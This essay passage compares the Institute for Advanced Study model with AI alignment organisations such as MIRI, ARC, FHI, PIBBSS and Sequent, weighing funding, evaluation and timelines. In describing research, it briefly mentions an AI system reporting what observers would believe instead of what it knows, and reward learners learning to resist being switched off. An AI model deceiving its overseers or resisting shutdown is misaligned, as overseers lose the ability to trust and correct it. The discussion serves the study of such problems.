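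AERES preferred the unplanned approach at IHES, where specialists in different subjects met by chance. Many visitors had said that such meetings changed the direction of their research. Their testimony is no better as evidence than Kavli's citations, because people remember the conversations that changed their careers and forget the months when they met nobody useful.

Levi's working groups at Stanford were a compromise. People proposed subjects they cared about and worked on them together. One group was to study how people form relationships in later life, and another, on the future of work, included a technology journalist from the *New York Times*. Levi expected some of the groups to fail.

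### Moving closer to universities and experiments

The Stanford centre joined Stanford University in 2008, partly because its endowment was small. Levi said donors were reluctant to pay academics to take a year off from teaching to do great work, since most people thought great work was already part of their job. The merger made it easier to work with the university's departments. But an institute that belongs to a university depends on the university's priorities, and may find it harder to support work that the departments don't value.

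Governments can also influence which subjects an institute studies. The Dublin institute opened with schools of Celtic studies and theoretical physics. *More People and Places in Irish Science and Technology* (McConnell, 1990) attributed this choice to de Valera's personal interests. Opponents called the institute a vanity project, and the debate in parliament was so heated that Schrödinger feared the physics school would be dropped as a compromise. The founding law let the government add schools it thought were in the public interest. In 1947 it added one for cosmic physics, which took over an old observatory outside Dublin. This gave the theorists colleagues who made observations, though the decision was made by politicians.

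IHES had more trouble recruiting physicists than mathematicians. By 2010 it had spent several years looking for a third physics professor. AERES thought that physicists feel they need a team and a large enough group of colleagues more than mathematicians do, so a post that offered only freedom attracted them less. This supports Feynman's view that physicists need other people's questions, although the salary may also have put candidates off.

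The mathematician Mikhail Gromov had also brought biology to IHES, and two biological researchers came with their teams. Gromov was free to explore a new field, and the teams gave the institute contact with problems outside mathematics. But AERES could not establish that the teams' work had international recognition, and wanted biologists to evaluate it. The IHES professors' ability to recognise a great geometer did not qualify them to judge biologists. An institute that wants experimenters also needs people who can judge their experiments.

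### Which changes keep the long horizon

Of these changes, small duties interfere least with research. A professor who gives six lectures a year, supervises two students and attends a weekly colloquium can still spend ten years on one problem, and must regularly explain it to somebody. A nearby university can supply the students, but the evaluations of IHES suggest that professors may not seek them out unless the job requires it. A post shared with a university, like the one Princeton offered Feynman, also gives a physicist access to experimenters without letting them choose the problem.

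Themes restrict people's choice of problem more, but usually only for a few months and only for those who wanted to come. The Institute's year on univalent foundations worked this way. A theme would restrict people much more if their salaries depended on it for ten years.

Short stays don't give fellows time for long projects, so fellows at Stanford or Berlin can spend seven years on a risky problem only if their universities let them, as Princeton University let Wiles. This works well in subjects with plenty of secure university posts. Where such posts are scarce, a fellow spends part of the year looking for the next job and has good reason to pick a problem that will produce a paper by spring.

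## Alignment organisations that have worked in a similar way

Several groups have paid people to work on AI alignment theory under conditions somewhat like the Institute's. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which spent most of the 2010s on agent foundations. The others are the theory team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also in Berkeley; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Oxford University closed in 2024; Orthogonal, a small European group; the PIBBSS fellowships; and Sequent, which started in June 2026. None of them has had a permanent faculty or an endowment large enough to fund its work.

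| | Money | Choosing people | Choosing topics | Deliverables | Contact with AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI in its research years | Gifts and grants | Workshops, interviews, shared research taste | Problems from MIRI's own agendas | None fixed | Very little until 2017, then its own software |
| ARC's theory team | Grants | A small salaried team | One shared agenda | None fixed | Small neural networks as test cases |
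| FHI | Grants, through Oxford | University research posts | Mostly the researchers' choice | Varied with the grant | Joint work with an AI company |
| Orthogonal | Sought grants | People already drawn to its agenda | The founder's agenda first | None fixed | None in its founding plan |
| PIBBSS | Grants | Applications, trial tasks, interviews | Fellows, with a mentor | A project during the stay | More since 2024 |
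| Sequent | Seeking $100–150 million | 40–80 staff planned | Several chosen areas | None with a date | Experiments alongside theory |

### MIRI's turn to theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the group turned to alignment. For some years it mostly wrote about the problem and built a community of people interested in it. In 2013 it made agent foundations its main work.

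MIRI's researchers had no classes to teach, but they weren't free to work on any mathematics they liked. They worked on problems from an agenda that MIRI published in 2014, such as how an agent can reason about a world that contains it and is larger than it is. In *2018 update*, Nate Soares (2018), who ran MIRI at the time, called the purpose of this work "deconfusion" and gave infinity as an example. When he was ten, he couldn't make sense of how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. By twenty he could think about it clearly, because he had learned the coherent concepts that mathematicians had worked out. MIRI hoped to make ideas such as "optimisation" similarly clear before anybody built a dangerous system.

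Soares's argument resembles Flexner's, and both used Maxwell as an example. But Flexner didn't mind how long the practical benefits took, while MIRI thought it had a deadline.

MIRI also had much less money than the Institute. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, reported that MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than it took in. Its reserves of about $2.5 million would have lasted a year and a half. Soares told the foundation that he would stop putting extra time into fundraising if MIRI could spend $3–4 million a year and had two years of reserves. At a 4.5% annual payout, MIRI would have needed an endowment of $67–89 million to cover that budget.

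MIRI chose people partly by whether they shared its sense of which problems mattered. Soares wrote that MIRI had needed an extremely close fit in research taste, and that only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up the work. Shlegeris, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, described workshops for technical people, interviews, and grants for people to spend three months learning machine learning. In 2017 MIRI set a goal of adding ten research staff over the following two years, but late in 2018 it reported a gain of only two. Shared taste makes it easier to work together on a strange subject, but leaves fewer people who might notice that the subject is the wrong one.

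### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known technical result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Standard probability theory has no good way to express uncertainty about mathematical statements that haven't been proved or disproved. If a statement follows from the axioms, its probability has to be 1, even if the proof would take a thousand years to find. Yet somebody who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of π can sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. The digit is fixed, so the uncertainty comes only from not having done the calculation.

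Garrabrant and his colleagues imagined a market that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical statement each day. The price serves as the statement's probability. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a separate program keeps proving theorems and adding them to a list. The traders are also programs, and each of them looks at the prices and decides what to buy and sell. A trader's total profit is

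profit = Σ sᵢ × (vᵢ − pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of shares in the i-th trade (negative for a sale), pᵢ is the price, and vᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

Many of these statements are still unsettled on any given day, so one calculates a trader's profit for every combination of true and false consistent with the theorems on the list. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

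Suppose that on each day n the market charges 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7. The digits seem to behave like random ones, so about one in ten of these shares should pay out. A trader that sells a share takes in 30 cents and pays out 10 cents on average. If it waits for some bets to settle before making more, it can keep doing this without ever risking more than a fixed sum. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so its prices for these digits must approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient program can predict the digits any better.

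Garrabrant and his colleagues also proved that a computer can calculate such prices. Their program works through an ever longer list of traders, limits each to a budget, and combines their trades into those of one big trader. It then looks for prices at which the big trader can't make money, whatever turns out to be true. One can picture it raising the price of anything the big trader buys and lowering the price of anything it sells. As long as small changes in price cause only small changes in the trades, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that there are prices at which this adjustment stops. At those prices the big trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The program can only approximate these prices, but it keeps the total error small.

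This requirement makes the prices obey the laws of probability in the long run. It also means that if a series of theorems follows a pattern that an efficient program can generate, the market comes to give them high prices long before anybody proves them. The market eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that its own axioms won't lead to a contradiction within some enormous number of steps. Gödel's theorem rules out a full proof of consistency from the same axioms, so a high probability takes the place of a proof. This is relevant to the problem of trusting a successor, where demanding a proof also causes trouble.

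But the guarantees apply only in the long run, so the prices on any particular day may be terrible. The program is also far too slow to use in practice. Soares didn't consider this a failure. He wrote that machine learning researchers weren't supposed to use logical induction, and that he was excited because nobody could write down any such theory a few years earlier. Mathematicians can check the proofs, as they could with most of the Institute's successes, but they can't check in the same way whether the theory brings anybody closer to an aligned AI system.

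### A foundation tries to grade the theory

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. Few people outside MIRI knew enough about its subject to judge the work, so the foundation organised its own review. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might add.

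Four of the five results were about probabilities for mathematical statements, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Two of the foundation's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The foundation also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review the papers, though it used only one outside reviewer for one paper because people with the right background were hard to find. MIRI hadn't written up the fifth result, logical induction, so Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, heard it in person. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The foundation's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

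Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which a reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared all the reviewed work to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers added that a supervised student would have done substantially more.

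The advisers also doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for safety. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so their doubt now looks more serious.

The grade is harsh but less precise than it sounds. It covered only five of MIRI's results, and the selection favoured newer staff. The remark about supervision was the advisers' opinion, and they had no supervised group to compare with MIRI. Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic. He may have understood the work better, but he had also collaborated with MIRI.

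MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the review is little evidence of how much progress it had made. But the prediction would also have come true if the work was weak, so it doesn't support MIRI's case either.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it wasn't sure of its own assessment and partly to reward MIRI for raising the alignment problem early. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years. It said this was largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. It was also less worried by then that a large grant would look like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of MIRI's research.

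One enthusiastic reader therefore helped raise MIRI's annual grant by a factor of two and a half. Flexner had started with mathematics because mathematicians largely agreed on who was good. Several able people spent months assessing MIRI's research, but the result still depended a good deal on whom the foundation asked.

### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme that needed engineers as well as mathematicians. Soares described it as a search for entirely new foundations for optimisation, which would lead to systems that were easier to understand and align than those trained by today's methods. The staff tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, but they did not work with the neural networks that most AI companies were building.

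In 2018 MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results and began keeping new work private unless staff decided to release it. One reason was that a better theory of how minds work might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares also reported that researchers had been avoiding ideas they might later regret sharing, and that they thought more freely in private. He added that writing papers took time and that outsiders would gain little from half-confused ideas.

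To support the last point, he compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which were less useful than the equations Maxwell later wrote down. But Faraday also published his experiments in a long series of papers, which Maxwell studied closely. If Faraday had kept everything to himself, Maxwell would have had much less to work with.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, to get useful criticism from visitors and scholars elsewhere, and to persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial. Several of them would reduce its contact with problems, and the policy made MIRI much more closed than the Institute, whose members publish, give seminars and go home with what they have learned.

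When the pandemic closed MIRI's Berkeley office in 2020, many researchers moved into shared houses in fairly rural places. Many of them found the quiet surprisingly helpful, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Meetings were more productive and people changed direction faster. In the biggest change, MIRI dropped the 2017 programme as its main effort.

Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Since most of the work was private, outsiders couldn't help him find out. He also said they had been moving too slowly for a field working against a deadline. A year earlier, MIRI had still described its progress as steady.

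This verdict was about the 2017 programme, though people sometimes quote it as if it were about agent foundations. MIRI's agent foundations work continued in public on a smaller scale. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

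MIRI was well funded during this period. It spent more than $7.4 million in 2020, over four times as much as in 2015. About two-thirds of the gifts it reported for 2020 came from Open Philanthropy.

### From theory to policy

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that alignment research had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". This judgment covered its theoretical work. MIRI no longer expected anybody to solve the technical problem in time, and it had been surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took the danger from AI after ChatGPT's release. It therefore prioritised policy and communications, mainly to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its agent foundations team left the same year.

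A commenter on the strategy update doubted that theory had had a fair trial, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem and that many of them started from similar assumptions. If so, slow progress would be weak evidence that the problem is too hard. The commenter pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest. This is a fair criticism of how MIRI chose people, although it doesn't show that a more varied group would have succeeded.

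Speaking personally in comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee judged the theory more favourably. The employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because it did a lot of good research and its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency, but said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. When another commenter asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, the employee replied that MIRI preferred donors who would pay for unusual experiments without a full justification of each one.

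MIRI now has more money than it did when theory was its main work. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, mostly on outreach, governance and running costs, and only a little on technical alignment research. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $3.4 million from its winter fundraiser, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who also funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The money roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. In November 2026 MIRI's list of updates was mostly about governance and public communication.

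So a lack of money doesn't explain why MIRI gave up on theory. Even with an endowment, people who expect a catastrophe within a decade or so might have made the same choice, because they would need results before then. The Institute has never had to set a deadline like that for its number theorists.

Like the Institute, MIRI gave its researchers quiet, freedom from teaching and time for abstract work. But its staff shared a mission and a research agenda, and it did not have many visitors with jobs elsewhere. This made it more like one of the Institute's schools running a special year on a single topic, but for much longer than a year.

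### ARC's theory team

Christiano founded ARC in 2021. Its theory team is smaller than MIRI was and has kept more closely to a single line of research. Its first report described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of a camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone, while the people watching see nothing wrong. ARC wanted to train such a system to report what it knows. But a system that says whatever the people watching would believe scores as well in training as an honest one, as long as people can judge the training examples correctly.

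ARC published the problem early and offered prizes for ideas, which drew outside criticism. It then turned to heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof. Mathematicians make such estimates when they treat two properties of numbers as independent until they find a reason not to. ARC wants to make similar estimates for neural networks, partly to gauge the risk of very rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An estimate based on how the network works might still reveal the risk.

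In 2024 ARC tried several methods of this kind on small language models. The theorists could then regularly check their ideas by comparing an estimate with the true failure rate where they could measure it. A separate ARC team that tested AI companies' models had become an independent organisation, METR, in 2023. Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, but the theory team carried on. It has salaried staff and a common agenda, so it is more like a small research group than like the Institute for Advanced Study.

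### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005. It was probably the closest of these organisations to the Institute in spirit. Its researchers came from several fields and had a lot of freedom to choose what they worked on. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the alignment problem.

It also did technical work, some of it with outside researchers. An AI system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being switched off, because it gets no reward while it is off. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind studied how to let people interrupt such a system repeatedly without teaching it to resist. They found that some existing learning methods already allow this. One of them estimates how good each action would be if the system acted as well as it could from then on, so in the long run the interruptions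 don't distort what it learns.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* reported that more than a hundred media articles mentioned this paper. It also described how Jan Leike, an FHI associate, worked with Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI to solve an old problem in game theory about players who try to learn one another's strategies. Each player has to consider the others' true strategies possible from the start, but those strategies may depend on what the others believe about that player. The game theory result probably attracted much less press, which shows that media coverage is a poor measure of the value of theoretical work.

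The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) got its money mostly from philanthropists. Wallsten (2026) reports in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that its income grew from about £1 million a year to several million. A 2018 grant was worth up to £13.3 million, part of it conditional on FHI hiring enough people. But Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew contracts in 2023, and the university closed FHI in April 2024.

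Wallsten blames a poor fit between FHI, a well-funded, interdisciplinary centre, and a faculty organised around degrees. FHI also blamed administrative friction, but Wallsten notes that some accounts mention controversies about its director. FHI depended on a faculty that could stop it from hiring even when donors were willing to pay. The Institute for Advanced Study has its own trustees and employs its own scholars, so Princeton University can't stop it from hiring.

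### Orthogonal and PIBBSS

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal to work on alignment through exact mathematical goals. Its main proposal, QACI, is meant to specify such a goal in terms of what a person would have answered if they had been given a different question. A very capable AI system could then work out the answer and act on it. Leake announced that several promising researchers intended to work full-time, and that the group was looking for funding and might run a fellowship. She expected significant progress within months to years.

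Orthogonal has published outlines of QACI, a proposed goal for an AI system, but nobody has shown that a system could follow such a goal. The group's plan also included few ways to find mistakes. The group intended to share much of its work only through unlisted posts, and it sought discussion mainly with MIRI, whose view of the risks it largely shared.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) is more like the Institute's membership scheme. Its summer fellowship brings in researchers from other subjects, such as physics, biology and law, and pairs them with mentors. It also supports some people for longer as affiliates. Applicants send a CV and a letter, write a research proposal as a trial task, and have an interview. The mentors make the final choice for the summer fellowship.

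Ryan Kidd, who helps run a larger training programme called MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He thought people who can link a new theory to experiments often need one or two years to develop, whereas the core MATS programme lasts ten weeks. He also worried that PIBBSS was moving away from strange ideas towards mainstream research on how neural networks work.

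Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, replied that after two years she hadn't been entirely happy with its research outputs. She had seen many interesting theories come to nothing because they got no feedback from the real world. She thought that people doing only theory struggle to tell where to go next, or whether they are making progress. PIBBSS had therefore begun to include some people who ran experiments on AI models, and she favoured a share of about 10–15%.

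Another reader objected that Charles Darwin, Claude Shannon and Sadi Carnot, a founder of thermodynamics, hadn't relied on quick feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, answered that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industrial advances of their day. Both men did study practical technology, Carnot in his writing on steam engines and Shannon in his work at Bell Labs. But neither tested an idea every week, so their careers are better evidence for the value of contact with real systems than for the value of quick feedback.

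The best example from PIBBSS itself is Adam Shai's work. He used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what one must remember about the past to predict the future. For some simple data sources, the theory specifies the geometric pattern that an ideal predictor's beliefs would form. Shai and his colleagues trained small language models on such data and found the pattern in the models' internal activity. The pattern might not have been there, so the experiment was a real test of the theory. But Ammann admitted that Shai's ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them.

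Like the Institute, PIBBSS brings in outsiders temporarily, but it has no permanent professors to receive them. Many of its fellows also have no permanent university job to go back to, so they need something to show their next employer, however free they are during the fellowship.

### Sequent

Sequent is the newest of these groups and plans to be the largest. It is a non-profit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Clark reported in *Import AI 461* that it wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and $100–150 million to start with, and that it would try to raise at least ten times as much if the first research went well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose safety work Sequent criticises.

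The founders call the companies' approach "essentially reactive" because companies fix each failure as they find it, without knowing when the fix will stop working. Sequent wants principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world. Ideally, it would prove that a superintelligent system is safe before anyone builds it, but it expects to settle for much less.

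It plans to work on several subjects at once, including learning theory, game theory, heuristic arguments, the personas that language models adopt, and scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems on work they can't easily check. The founders hope work on each subject will help with the others. For example, learning theory and research on personas might show which parts of training to adjust, and oversight methods might show by how much.

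Sequent has had only a few months to produce results, so it can only be judged on its plan. It avoids two of MIRI's weaknesses by combining theory with experiments and by backing several approaches. Its funding differs from the Institute's. As an endowment, $100–150 million would provide $4.5–6.75 million a year, enough for about 14 to 21 people at the Institute's average cost. Sequent wants several times as many, so it will have to spend the money and show enough progress to raise more. This suits people who think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, but it gives researchers little security to work on a problem that might take ten.

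### A proposal for 14 scholars

The plan that most openly follows the Institute's design is for an institute on AI governance, the rules and institutions that control how people develop AI. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published it in March 2026 as his personal view. He argues that governments lack even a shared vocabulary for AI governance, and that a small independent institute should spend a decade or more working one out. He compares this proposed institute to the Institute for Advanced Study, "though much smaller".

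The proposed institute would have ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers, with no teaching or committee duties. Each senior scholar would have an individual appointment and follow their own research agenda. Each year, 20 to 30 visitors would come for three to six months. Wallsten wants to put the institute well away from Washington so that the scholars can think without lobbying or networking.

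| Yearly budget | $ million |
|---|---|
| Scholars, visitors and data | 4.80 |
| Editing and meetings | 1.57 |
| Leadership and administration | 2.45 |
| Buildings, travel, benefits and reserve | 2.80 |
| Total | 11.62 |

If we count 25 visitors as well as the 14 resident scholars, this comes to about $298,000 per person, close to the Institute's $325,000. The visitors' budget looks tight, though. Wallsten sets aside $1.5 million for them and proposes stipends of $50,000 to $75,000. Thirty visitors on the lowest stipend would use the whole sum, leaving nothing for travel or housing.

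Wallsten rounds the total up to $12 million a year and suggests an endowment of $250 million, which would cover it at a spending rate of 5%. At 4.5%, the institute would need

$12 million / 0.045 ≈ $267 million.

He suggests that AI companies provide the money through an irrevocable trust, with no board seats for donors. This would protect the scholars better than MIRI's or FHI's arrangements did, but it may also be the hardest part to achieve. Wallsten mentions that the founders of the Santa Fe Institute, a small interdisciplinary centre that he takes as a model, hoped for an endowment of $300 million. Forty years later, the institute runs on $9–11 million a year and often has a deficit.

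Wallsten also expects results sooner than the comparison with Princeton suggests. The institute would publish a yearly assessment of whether AI companies' safety policies actually restrain them, analyse failures after they happen, and prepare scenarios for regulators. If its research hadn't demonstrably influenced any policy, regulation or company decision after five years, he thinks the founders should redesign it or give it up. He doesn't explain who would write the yearly assessment if none of the 14 scholars wanted to.

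Wallsten argues that the scholars wouldn't need access to AI models, because their questions are about companies, governments and incentives. He points out that the nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation developed their theories without handling uranium. But RAND worked closely with the US Air Force, and Albert Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases relied on detailed military information. A scholar studying whether a company follows its own safety policy may likewise need inside information, which is hard to get from a campus with no ties to the industry.

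## Whether the model fits alignment theory

Someone who wants to copy the Institute for conceptual alignment research has to believe roughly four things:

1. Able people produce useful theory if a funder leaves them alone.
2. Researchers in the field can tell who those people are.
3. There is enough time for slow work to pay off.
4. People who follow their curiosity will find the problems that alignment needs solved.

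All four were plausible for mathematics in 1930. Flexner could ask mathematicians who was best and get similar answers, he had no deadline, and he didn't mind which theorems his professors proved. Alignment theory differs from mathematics on each of these points, though sometimes by less than critics suggest.

### Whether able people produce useful theory if left alone

The Institute's mathematicians could safely work for years without supervision because other people could check their proofs at the end. Researchers in agent foundations also prove theorems, but much of their work is proposing definitions of words such as "goal" and "agency", and nobody can prove that a definition is the right one.

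Theorems about goals could be correct and still not help predict whether an AI system will resist being switched off, if they rest on a poor definition of a goal. Suppose a researcher says that a system has a goal if it ends up in the same state from many different starting points. By this definition, a marble in a bowl has a goal, because it always comes to rest at the bottom. A chess program may not have one, because it can win in millions of different positions.

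Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, wrote on LessWrong in 2025 that the field is not really mathematics or science. Scientists validate a theory by predicting new observations, while mathematicians only have to derive theorems from axioms, which don't need to describe anything real. Altair wants his mathematics to describe something real, but finds it hard to think of an experiment that would bear on it.

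In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some research by a number that should go up, such as a test score, and ordinary science by experiments and formal methods such as proof. They can judge what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks humans have a pretty weak record of judging conceptual research, because the disagreements last so long. He puts some alignment research in this group, including attempts to understand agency and formalise concepts. If he is right, a researcher left free to work in this area is in a position more like Einstein's when he worked on his unified theory than Wiles's when he worked on Fermat's Last Theorem.

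Some people therefore want theorists to experiment on AI models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that basically all progress in deep learning had been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions". He expected alignment to go the same way, so he was sceptical of Christiano's mathematical work at ARC. Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS took a milder position in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He objected only to the idea that theorists need long periods of philosophy before they work with a real system. He accepted that today's models are proxies for the systems people worry about, and that forgetting this also leads to mistakes.

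Other researchers worry that these proxies will mislead. Soares argued in 2022 that an AI system's abilities may at some point improve very suddenly and broadly, and that its alignment won't keep up. The system could then lose properties that people had observed when it was weaker. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people had so far met only the easy version of the problem, because they could still easily verify that a misbehaving model was misaligned. A commenter doubted that one kind of failure, in which a model adopts a bad persona, would get much harder. The commenter argued that models learn these personas from their training text, so the personas are only as capable as humans.

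The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because an experiment can do more to refute a general theory than to confirm it. A theory of agency that covers every learning system also covers today's language models. If it fails on a small one, something is wrong with the theory, though success wouldn't show that it holds for a superintelligence. Soares gave a good reason to distrust a successful test, but that doesn't justify skipping the test. The exception is a theory that applies only to systems far more capable than the people overseeing them, since it may predict nothing about any existing system.

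People can also come to trust a definition without experiments. In the 1930s logicians wanted to define what it means to calculate something by following rules. Alonzo Church of Princeton University proposed a definition, but Gödel found it unconvincing. Then Alan Turing, working in Cambridge, described an imaginary machine that imitated a person calculating with pencil and paper. The machine could calculate exactly the same functions as Church's system. Gödel accepted Turing's definition, and mathematicians still use it. Turing had no electronic computer to test it on. He persuaded people partly because he analysed the act of calculating so carefully, and partly because two very different definitions had proved equivalent.

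An institute could try to arrange this kind of check by asking several groups to define "goal" separately, then seeing whether their definitions agree. This would work only if the groups started from different assumptions, which MIRI's staff mostly did not. Agent foundations doesn't yet seem to have comparable agreement about "goal" or "agency".

It is reasonable to leave people alone while they look for a proof, but people looking for a definition need somebody to arrange tests of the definitions they propose, which a quiet office doesn't provide.

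### Whether peers can pick the right people

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some of the best data on how far alignment researchers agree. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues who had judged the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

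The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Where they reported strong confidence, agreement with people outside the pair rose from 59% to 68%. Across all judgments, it fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. A hiring committee that talks for an hour and then votes may therefore gain little from the discussion, unless its members record how sure they are and give less weight to the votes they are unsure about.

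Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, which a slower process would fix. More time to read wouldn't settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% that arose because people weighted or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently.

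Choosing people should be somewhat easier than choosing proposals, because a person has a track record. The researchers also had little time, about ten minutes per proposal including discussion, as calculated by a commenter on the *TASTE* announcement. But these were proposals for experiments, and researchers probably agree even less about conceptual work. Carlsmith reports that some people in the field think conceptual work is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. When Ryan Kidd explained his grant to PIBBSS, he said he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts.

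One way round this is to rely on the judgment of an older field. In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that people need roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist before they can see how to approach the hard problems. He thought the field had recruited too many ordinary science undergraduates through student clubs. An institute could follow his advice by hiring mathematicians and physicists whom their own colleagues rate highly, much as Flexner did. Alignment researchers would then not have to agree about alignment.

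A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay wrote that Wentworth had got several checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in the MATS training programme, and that he was mostly complaining that other researchers didn't share his taste. A more basic problem is that physicists and mathematicians can tell who is good at solving hard technical problems, but not who will choose a useful definition of agency. Peer selection can therefore find strong technical people for alignment theory, but it can't yet find those with good judgment about what to work on.

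This makes permanent posts riskier than they were for mathematics. It is also a reason to let several people each pick a few researchers on their own. A committee whose members rarely agree, but who must approve every appointment by majority, will tend to hire people nobody objects to.

### Whether there is enough time

Suppose that each of n researchers makes a breakthrough on average once in T years. Over H years they will make nH/T breakthroughs on average. If breakthroughs come at a steady rate and independently of one another, the chance of at least one is

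1 − exp(−nH/T)

In an invented example, an institute has 20 researchers who each make a breakthrough once in 200 years on average, so most never make one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 39% within five years and 95% within 30. An institute that looks like a safe bet over a generation would therefore more likely than not fail over five years.

Assuming independence is optimistic, since researchers at one institute talk to each other and often share a starting point. The table shows a few variations of the example.

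| 20 researchers, each with a breakthrough once in 200 years | Within 5 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 39% | 95% |
| Each needs two years to get started | 26% | 94% |
| All share one approach, with an even chance that it can't work | 20% | 48% |
| Ten on each of two unrelated approaches, each with an even chance that it can't work | 21% | 63% |

If everyone at the institute takes the same approach, and that approach has an even chance of being hopeless, the institute's chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many people it hires. Adding a second approach helps a lot over 30 years but hardly at all over five, because too few breakthroughs happen in that time.

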